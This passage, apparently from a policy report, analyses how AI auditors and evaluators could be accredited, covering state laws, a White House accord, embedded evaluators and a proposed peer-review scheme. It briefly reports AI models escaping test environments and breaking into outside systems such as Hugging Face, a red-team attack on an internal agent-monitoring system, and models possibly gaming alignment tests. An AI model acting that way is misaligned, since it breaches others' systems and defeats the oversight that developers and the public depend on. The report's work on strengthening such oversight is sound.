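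Earlier drafts offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, private bodies would have certified AI models themselves and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient body. The final version reduces that risk, but it may attract few customers.

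In the same drafts, the Attorney General would have designated the certifying bodies for three years at a time. A January 2026 version gave the work to a new AI standards and safety commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, as the source of that version. Further amendments replaced the commission with the existing agency, and the Senate accepted the final text by 37 votes to none.

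The loss of the three-year term is a pity. Human rights institutions with A status must reapply every five years, so they are reviewed even when nobody has complained. Under SB 813, a review will happen only if someone at the agency decides to start it.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 covers more auditors but requires less of them. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering.

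SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, it could exclude much of what AI evaluators do. For example, if a developer asks an evaluator to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and no law requires the test, the evaluator might never have to register.

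An auditor registers by supplying information about itself and paying an annual fee. The agency publishes the information and issues a number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The official summary mentions no test of competence, so registration is not accreditation. Customers could easily mistake the number in an advertisement for a state endorsement.

Registered auditors do have to follow rules of conduct. They must give the company a report with a signed statement that the audit complied with the law. They may not take on an audit if they have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

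Removal from the register would be a harsher penalty than losing a designation under SB 813, because an auditor must be registered to do covered audits but does not need a designation. California's strongest sanction will therefore be in the law that does not test auditors' competence.

The rules on changing jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. Earlier versions barred an auditor from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. The general rule on employment ties may still cover an auditor who has just left the company, but the agency would have to argue that case by case.

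Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are partly exempt from the reporting and independence rules. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. The exemption spares accountants a second set of independence rules, but the board may know little about AI.

CIO Dive describes the two laws as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. The agency has more than a year to write the criteria and more than two years to open the register.

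### Illinois and Connecticut

Unlike California's laws, Illinois's SB 315 creates demand for audits by requiring large developers to have one every year from 2028, but it names no authority to approve the auditors.

| Law | Who approves auditors | How long approval lasts | Who must have an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No fixed term | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register with the agency | Auditors pay an annual fee | Nobody |
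| Illinois SB 315 | No authority named | Not applicable | Large developers, every year from 2028 |

In Gujarat, auditors chosen by the factories they audited often filed false reports, even though the state had certified them. Illinois risks the same problem, because a large developer there can choose its auditor without any official check on whether the auditor is competent.

California's criteria are due by the start of 2028, the year the Illinois audits begin. Illinois could partly remedy the problem by amending its law to accept only auditors that California or another recognised body has approved, so that it would not need to build its own system. Until then, developers could voluntarily choose a California-designated auditor, if the agency has designated any.

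Connecticut's HB 5222 starts on a smaller scale, with a pilot scheme of up to five approved bodies. A pilot is a good way to learn whether approved auditors using different methods reach similar conclusions about similar systems, and California could use the findings when it revises its criteria. But with so few bodies, Connecticut may find it hard to suspend one. The UN had this problem when its carbon scheme had few auditors.

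### The bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on AI auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news site Transformer, compares the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

They differ in how far the government would go:

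- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

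A government evaluator inside a company does not depend on that company for its next contract, which removes the main weakness of the private arrangements. But the government would need enough skilled people, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would also be well suited to license private auditors.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so the state rules on auditors could continue alongside them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind.

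### What the companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia; OpenAI's president; and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

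It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
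4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause to recent incidents at three of the signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

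Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's third commitment, under which an outside auditor must assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an honest auditor could give it a clean report even if its controls are weak, as long as they work as planned. A published standard for the controls would solve this problem. The accord does not contain one, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

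The accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the company. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to cover an accounting firm, a certification body or a nonprofit such as METR. None of the four layers requires the auditor's findings to be published, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

### The December deadlines

The accord itself gave no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan lists them:

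| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

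The accord is entirely voluntary, and the board meeting is only an aim. Stan points out that there is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for it to check. The auditor might use January to comment on the draft standards. This could improve them, but the auditor would then be helping to design the controls it was about to assess.

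The auditor's purpose is not entirely clear. The September text calls for an assessment of whether the controls work. Under the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work on the models themselves. A firm that can assess the controls may not be able to do that monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, who might satisfy either wording.

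### What auditors think is missing

People who sell audits have made some of the sharpest criticisms of the accord. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Desai's examples include a firm that assesses safety controls it helped to design, and an auditor that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as approval of the whole system. To prevent this, she wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties before work begins, have the quality of their work independently checked, and state in their reports what they left out.

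A second auditor, Patrick Sullivan at the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms would probably gain from the rules they are asking for. Schellman already provides accredited AI assurance, so requiring accreditation would favour it over unaccredited evaluators. Sullivan acknowledges that auditors would be among those who benefit. Their argument is still good, because it matches what happened in Gujarat, where factories paid less for an audit than a proper one cost. Desai also concedes that neither professional auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

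Other critics doubt that better rules for auditors would be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* considers the safeguards sensible but notes that nothing compels companies to adopt them. It expects companies to keep racing until their losses from safety failures exceed their gains from moving fast. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation instead. An auditor can tell a board that a control has failed, but under the accord nobody outside the company can make the board act.

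### The case for self-regulation

On the day of the signing, the vice president stressed that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies would take it seriously because their survival would be at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

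He also made a practical argument, telling reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. He pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies to handle people who misuse the models. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had already made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

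Johnson's point about speed is the strongest of these. A detailed statute on how to test AI models could be out of date before it took effect. But that is a reason to keep technical methods out of statutes, as California did by leaving them to an agency that must review its criteria regularly. Rules on who may audit whom would go out of date much more slowly, because an auditor who owns shares in the company has a conflict of interest whatever the model can do.

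Complexity is a reason to use skilled outsiders with good access, and the accord calls for outsiders. The argument from survival is stronger, since a visible disaster could ruin a company. However, Arthur Andersen's survival also depended on the quality of its audits. Managers under pressure to release a product may accept a small risk of disaster, particularly if other people would bear most of the harm. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball notes that OpenAI now faces a class action over that incident.

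Londono (2026) wrote *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He is more favourable, seeing the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord commits six rival companies to outside assessment and a role for their boards. Future laws could build on these commitments, and customers can now ask each company to name its auditor.

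### Why this is not peer review of auditors

The accord does not have companies review one another, as human rights institutions and accounting firms do, although Trump also said of the companies that "they're really going to be policing each other." Its four layers all operate within one company or between that company and the auditor it hires. Google and Anthropic, for example, do not examine each other's controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms more accurately as an instruction to "police yourselves".

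Even if the companies did inspect one another, that would be peer review of AI developers. In peer review of auditors, METR, for example, would check whether Accenture has the skills and independence to evaluate a model. A committee of other evaluators would then review Accenture's work, and the companies under audit would have no vote.

If developers policed one another, each would also have to show its closest competitors how its models work and where their defences are weak. Competitors might be harsh to slow a rival down, or lenient because they expected the same in return. Evaluators have similar temptations when they compete for clients, but they have less to gain from a developer's trade secrets.

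The six companies that signed the accord could still use their regular meetings to improve the auditing. They could agree to hire only auditors that meet a published standard, and let someone else decide which auditors meet it.

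## Whether AI evaluators can review one another

AI evaluators could not yet run a credible peer review scheme on their own. There are too few of them, many work for the same companies, and they have not agreed on how to test for some of the most serious risks. AI companies also control much of the evidence a reviewer would need.

Peer review of auditors needs four things:

- enough qualified peers, so that the same few people are not always judging one another;
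- peers with no stake in the result;
- agreed methods, so that a reviewer can tell a bad test from an unfamiliar one;
- access to the work under review, including the evidence behind its conclusions.

National human rights institutions are better placed on the first three. About 90 of them can review others, nearly all of these monitor different governments, and the Paris Principles give them an agreed text. Access is their weak point because the accreditation committee does not re-examine past investigations.

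### Who evaluates AI systems in late 2026

Four kinds of organisation do this work or are moving into it.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | Strength as a reviewer | Weakness as a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators, mostly nonprofits | METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Transluce | Experience of testing frontier models | Few in number, with clients in common |
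| Government institutes | The AI institutes of the UK, Singapore and Kenya | Public funding | Not all of them run the models in joint tests |
| Professional services firms | Accenture | Many staff | Often sell AI companies' products |
| Certification and audit firms | BSI, Schellman, A-LIGN, UL Solutions | Experience of audit rules and records | May never have tested a frontier model |

Few of the listed organisations could check another's test of a frontier model by repeating it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of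 it running a model. Adan and colleagues point out that it might still have been able to, but an accreditor could not assume that all ten institutes were capable reviewers.

### The September promises to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both promises and the two trials that came before them.

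In the first trial, in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

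Anthropic's current arrangement is larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team the company announced on 15 October has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Accenture's role could do more to relieve the shortage of evaluators. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

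But Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use its Claude models. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

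Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it may well meet them. But one part of the firm judges whether Claude is safe while another earns money when businesses adopt it. Other professional services firms would have the same problem. For example, Deloitte, which reviewed Arthur Andersen shortly before Andersen's collapse, is listed on Anthropic's *Service partners* page.

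### How shared clients use up the reviewers

Suppose there are 12 AI auditors and six AI companies, and each auditor works for three companies chosen at random. One auditor comes up for review, and the accreditor wants a peer reviewer that shares no clients with that auditor.

There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. Only one avoids all three of the auditor's clients, so the chance that a given peer has no client in common is 1 in 20. With 11 peers, the expected number of eligible reviewers is 11 × 1/20, or about 0.6. The chance that there would be none is 57 per cent. The chance of finding four, enough for a committee the size of the one that reviews human rights institutions, is less than 1 in 600.

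The result depends heavily on how many clients each auditor has:

| Clients per auditor | Chance that a given peer shares none | Expected eligible peers out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 2 in 5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 0.6 |
| 4 | None | 0 |

An accreditor could therefore solve much of the problem by limiting each auditor to one client. Each company would then have two auditors on average instead of six. Two might be enough if every auditor could do every kind of work, but an auditor that tests for biological risks may know little about hacking. Specialisation also shrinks the pool of reviewers. If only four of the 12 auditors tested for biological risks, each would have at most three qualified peers, before the accreditor excluded any that shared a client with it.

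Companies tend to want the few evaluators with a strong reputation, which makes the overlap in clients worse than if they chose at random. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic, Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's assessors, and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident alongside METR. A strict rule against shared clients would bar all four from reviewing METR.

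A rule that bars evaluators from reviewing peers with whom they share a client may be too strict. A shared client matters because a reviewer that found METR had been too easy on Anthropic would embarrass its own client as well as METR. The reviewer might also be tempted to be harsh in the hope of taking over METR's contract. These pressures are weaker if the reviewer worked for Anthropic only briefly, or on something unrelated. An accreditor could exclude only peers with a recent or substantial contract, but it would then have to decide what counts as substantial.

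### Shared friends and a shared outlook

A peer reviewer may think like the evaluator it reviews even if the two share no clients. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, who worry that close social ties between evaluators and company staff could create an ideological "monoculture", in which everyone has similar ideas about which AI risks matter. A panel drawn from such a group might approve a thorough study of whether a model could escape human control without noticing that nobody had tested whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

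This description comes from people who know the field, but it does not measure how often shared views change a finding. There is also some evidence on the other side, since METR has been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the danger of AI taking over AI research, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, but published both its original and updated reviews and recommended that readers use the original. Criticising another evaluator could be harder, particularly one that may later sit on the panel reviewing METR.

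A formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to AI auditors gives an idea of how much a shared outlook could cost:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of n reviewers provides the equivalent of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions, where r is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Four reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 provide only 1.6 independent opinions, and adding more reviewers of the same kind can never raise that figure above two. The formula comes from survey sampling and can apply to people as well as AI systems, though nobody has measured the correlation for AI evaluators. It suggests that one reviewer with a different background would add more than several with the same background.

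### How far evaluators agree on methods

A peer reviewer needs a standard to judge an evaluation against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on the tests. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a peer reviewer would have no accepted way to decide between them.

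Research on AI audits more broadly is also unsettled. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about system integration audits, which examine how an AI system works with other components, other systems and its surroundings. An audit of a diagnostic tool, for example, might cover how doctors use its recommendations as well as its accuracy.

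Of the 58 documents, 55 per cent did not use the term "auditor" for anyone involved. The rest seldom specified the auditor's position or qualifications. Most of the documents (65.5 per cent) were concepts or proposals for an audit, not applications of an existing method. Together the documents listed 33 qualities that an audit might assess, such as robustness, fairness and transparency. Some claimed to audit a whole system but measured only the model.

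These figures are a weak guide to how METR or Apollo tests a frontier model today, because Davis and colleagues finished their searches in November 2024 and about a third of the documents concerned healthcare. But the figures do suggest that a reviewer could not settle a dispute about an audit by looking up the accepted method in the research literature.

Evaluators have made more progress on working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum issued a standard, AEF-1, in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model. It must also have enough time and computing power, and control the scope and methods of its evaluation and how it presents the results. Staff from METR and Transluce helped write AEF-1, much as human rights institutions wrote the Paris Principles. Peers could already use AEF-1 to check whether an evaluation met these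 conditions, but not whether the evaluator had chosen the right test.

Some faults are also plain enough for peers to find without an agreed method. The same outside partner built all four tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and incidents at three AI companies involved a single supplier. A competent reviewer could have asked whether the test environment was properly sealed off. But a reviewer that used the same supplier might have had the same flaw in its own tests and not thought to ask.

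Peers could also compare what an evaluator did with what it had planned. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing begins, and to justify any later changes. A reviewer could then spot an evaluator that had dropped an inconvenient test, even if experts disagreed about how good the test was.

### What a reviewer would be allowed to see

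Kalkar and colleagues report that AI companies have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and set very short deadlines. They also cite Reuters' October account of a dispute over what evaluators can publish. Both problems would affect a peer reviewer too. If an evaluator had only a week and limited access, a reviewer might not be able to tell from its files whether a missing test was the evaluator's fault or the company's.

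METR's agreement with Anthropic only partly resolves the dispute over publication, because it protects METR's conclusions but does not stop Anthropic from redacting the evidence. Boero (2026) reported in October, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that the company would have no veto over METR's conclusions. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

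METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This is much better than a report with unmarked gaps. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, a concern that is legitimate as well as commercial.

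The redactions are still a serious obstacle to peer review. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. A second evaluator's opinion would be most useful on this evidence, but an evaluator who had only the published report could not give one.

Private access makes a difference. In its public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that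 the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A peer checking that judgement would need to read the private version too.

Rules that protect a company's secrets may also prevent peer reviewers from seeing an evaluator's work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting embedded evaluators, supervising them and limiting what they can take off the premises. These precautions are sensible, but they could leave most of an evaluator's working files inside the company. METR's team at Anthropic already uses the company's equipment. An accreditor might then need Anthropic's permission to check whether METR had evaluated the company rigorously enough.

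This makes it hard to satisfy two of the conditions at once. The peers most likely to have clearance at Anthropic already work for it, so they share a client with METR. A peer that works only for OpenAI has no such tie, but Anthropic would have good reason to withhold information from it that could help a rival. Accounting inspectors avoid this problem because they work for a regulator, and the law lets them read the files.

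### Whether anyone else could judge the work

Supporters of peer review can reply that only peers can judge this work. An accountant can check whether an evaluator's staff own shares in Anthropic, or whether a report matches the notes behind it. But someone who has tried to break a monitoring system is better able to judge whether three weeks was long enough to find the weaknesses in one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also says that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

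This is a good argument for involving peers, but not for leaving the decision to them. Not all qualified people work for organisations that sell evaluations. Government institutes are the most promising alternative. They do not compete with METR or Accenture for contracts, and some of them run frontier models themselves. Their main weakness is that developers decide who can test their models and on what terms, unless a law requires access. An institute that needs a company's cooperation for its own tests may hesitate to condemn an evaluator that the company likes. Its government may also want the country's AI companies to do well.

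Universities could supply reviewers too. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge worked with Brundage and colleagues on their proposals for AI auditing. Academics do not usually need repeat business from an AI company, but many rely on companies for computing power or access to models. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this dependence can put pressure on researchers even when nobody censors them. An accreditor should therefore ask academic reviewers about free computing credits as well as fees and shares.

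People from other fields can judge the substance of an evaluation as well as its paperwork. Security testers can check whether a test environment is sealed, and statisticians can tell whether a result could easily have arisen by chance. Forensic scientists have long experience of managing bias among experts who believe they are impartial.

Forensic laboratories also use proficiency tests to see how well their staff perform analyses, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend something similar for AI evaluators. An accreditor could give several evaluators the same model with a hidden fault and see which of them found it. This would not require access to any company's secrets, and the evaluators could use whatever methods they liked. But the test would show only whether they could find the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

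## A peer accreditation scheme for AI auditors, worked through

No published proposal appears to apply the human rights accreditation model to AI auditors, so this section constructs its own scheme. The procedure comes from GANHRI, and most of the safeguards come from two 2026 papers that propose other ways to oversee AI auditors.

### The two nearest proposals

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work among several new bodies. An oversight body would approve auditors and check their work. A fund administrator would collect fees from AI companies, choose an auditor for each job and pay it. An arbitration authority would make binding decisions in disputes over access. If a company contested a finding, one or more other approved auditors would give a second opinion. This is the only part of the design in which auditors would judge each other's work.

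The proposed precedent for the oversight body is ABET, which accredits engineering degrees. ABET shows that a private nonprofit can organise expert review. The precedent is only partly apt, because engineering departments teach students, while AI auditors judge the companies that pay them. ABET therefore does not show how to keep an auditor honest about a paying client.

The pooled fund is meant to solve that problem. Companies would pay a compulsory fee on a sliding scale. Auditors would bid for each job with a plan of their questions, methods and evidence, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A company could object to the chosen auditor over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick another. The fund would pay auditors as they completed each stage of the work, with nothing extra for finding more failures.

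A compulsory fee needs a law. Without one, companies could put money in a trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta cannot take back the initial $130 million, which was meant to last six years, but the board depends on Meta for further money. A similar trust for AI audits would protect auditors less well once the initial money ran out and they needed more.

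Brundage and colleagues concentrate on auditors' independence. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. People moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. If a long period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. Individuals would earn a basic credential and then specialist ones, for example in biosecurity. Organisations could be accredited based on their credentialed staff and quality controls.

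They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client. Other fields often cap the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client at 10 or 15 per cent, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would work for frontier AI. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7 per cent of its income from each company, which is above both limits.

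A revenue limit also pushes each auditor to take more clients, and the more clients auditors share, the fewer impartial peers are left to review them. A pooled fund would remove this problem, because an auditor could examine a single company without being paid by it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called for progress towards alternative payment models by the end of the year. The accord signed in September lets each company hire its own auditor.

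### The Paris Principles, clause by clause

Most of the principles have a workable equivalent for AI auditors. The first column follows the UN General Assembly's text, except for the rule on seconded staff, which comes from the accreditation committee's General Observations.

| Requirement for a human rights institution | Test for an AI auditor | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate: a broad remit in a constitution or statute | The auditor chooses its questions and methods within an agreed scope, and the company cannot narrow them midway | Signed contract, and an audit plan dated before testing began |
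| Plural membership: links with many parts of society | The team includes people who know the setting where the system will be used, and the board includes people from outside the AI industry | List of staff and board members with their past employers |
| Secure tenure: an official act fixes each member's term | Nobody can remove a lead auditor or end an audit because of an unwelcome finding | Termination clauses in the client's contract and the lead auditor's |
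| Funding: enough money, without financial control by the government | No company and its affiliates supply more than a set share of income, and no fee depends on the result | Audited accounts, with clients grouped by owner |
| No seconded staff in sensitive posts | The auditor employs everyone on the audit, and nobody has a right to return to the company | Payroll records and employment contracts |
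| Access to evidence: power to hear any person and obtain necessary documents | The auditor can test the model, read records, interview staff, and report that the evidence was insufficient | Log of every request and the company's answer |
| Freedom to publish: power to address the public directly | The auditor can publish its conclusion and limits, and say where the company removed material | Publication clause, with the full and public versions of a past report |

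The first row involves more work than it appears to. GANHRI can read one founding law for each institution, but an AI auditor has a new contract with every client and may be free at one company and constrained at another. An accreditor would have to read all the contracts or insist on standard terms. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, would be a good starting point.

An accreditor who applied some clauses literally would reach the wrong decision. Under the principles, funding should let an institution have its "own staff and premises", but METR's team at Anthropic works in the company's offices on the company's equipment, for sound security reasons. A better test is whether the auditor controls its own record of the work. The auditor could deposit a sealed copy of its notes with the accreditor so that the company could not alter them later.

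The current observation on secondment restricts the use of government staff and calls for hiring decisions to be made independently of government, according to the Asia Pacific Forum. An early version by the Sub-Committee on Accreditation, since replaced, kept seconded staff out of senior posts and limited them to 25 per cent of the workforce, or 50 per cent at most. Neither figure would suit an AI audit. In a team of four, one tester on loan from the company is already 25 per cent, and that person might be the only one who understands the system.

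The funding row needs a further condition. GANHRI expects an institution to be able to allocate its money according to its own priorities. An AI auditor with 40 days at a company should likewise be able to decide how many to spend on each test.

Consulting work is harder to classify. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid auditors to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, but advising other companies may be useful experience. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance concerned with privacy and free expression in the technology industry, keeps a list called *Accredited Assessors*. One firm's entry mentions advice to Brave, Mozilla and Bumble. An accreditor could accept such a firm for audits of other companies, provided that the accreditor had the firm's full client list.

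Ghanem and Al-Bander identify two problems that the Paris Principles have no clause on: AI tools that share the audited system's blind spots, and evidence that the company could have altered. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on both, and on who controls the auditor, and take the lowest of the three as the overall grade. An outside firm paid by the company gets a 2 for control. If it relies on logs that the company could have edited, it gets a 1 for evidence, so the audit gets no more than a 1 overall. The rule is harsh, but it stops a better grade for control from making up for untrustworthy evidence. Because the grades describe single audits, an accreditor could require auditors to publish them with each report.

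### What does not carry over

AI auditors compete for clients, unlike the human rights commissions of India and Nepal, which each work in their own country. A reviewer that fails an applicant may therefore gain one of the applicant's clients. To prevent this, the scheme needs a rule that for, say, two years after a review, the reviewer may not take on a client of the auditor it reviewed.

The Paris Principles include almost no test of technical skill, so an AI accreditor would have to add proficiency tests with planted faults and approve auditors separately for each kind of work.

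Five years between reviews is too long. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, so a five-year accreditation could span some 30 releases by one company. They describe an Ohio bill that would let the state revoke a licence if the auditor's methods became obsolete. Two years would be a reasonable term, with an earlier review if the auditor changed owners, lost key staff or missed a serious fault.

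Some of the scheme's rules can be revised less often than others. GANHRI's observation on appointing members dates from February 2018, and GANHRI was still reviewing its observations when the Bureau met to consider India's challenge. That pace is tolerable for rules on conflicts of interest, but requirements on how to test a model belong in a separate annex that the accreditor can revise every few months.

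AI auditors would also have no use for the speaking rights at the UN that come with A status. They want work, so the best reward would be eligibility for audits that the law requires. Illinois already requires its auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, as quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, but does not specify who decides whether they are. The state could accept accreditation as proof of both. Alternatively, governments buying AI for health care or defence could require an audit by an accredited auditor, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Without such a reward, few auditors would apply, and the scheme would have too few members to carry out peer reviews.

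### An invented auditor applies

Larkfield is an invented firm of 24 people with an annual income of $6 million. It applies for accreditation in two kinds of work: testing whether AI models can break into computer networks, and testing whether they can help someone make a biological weapon.

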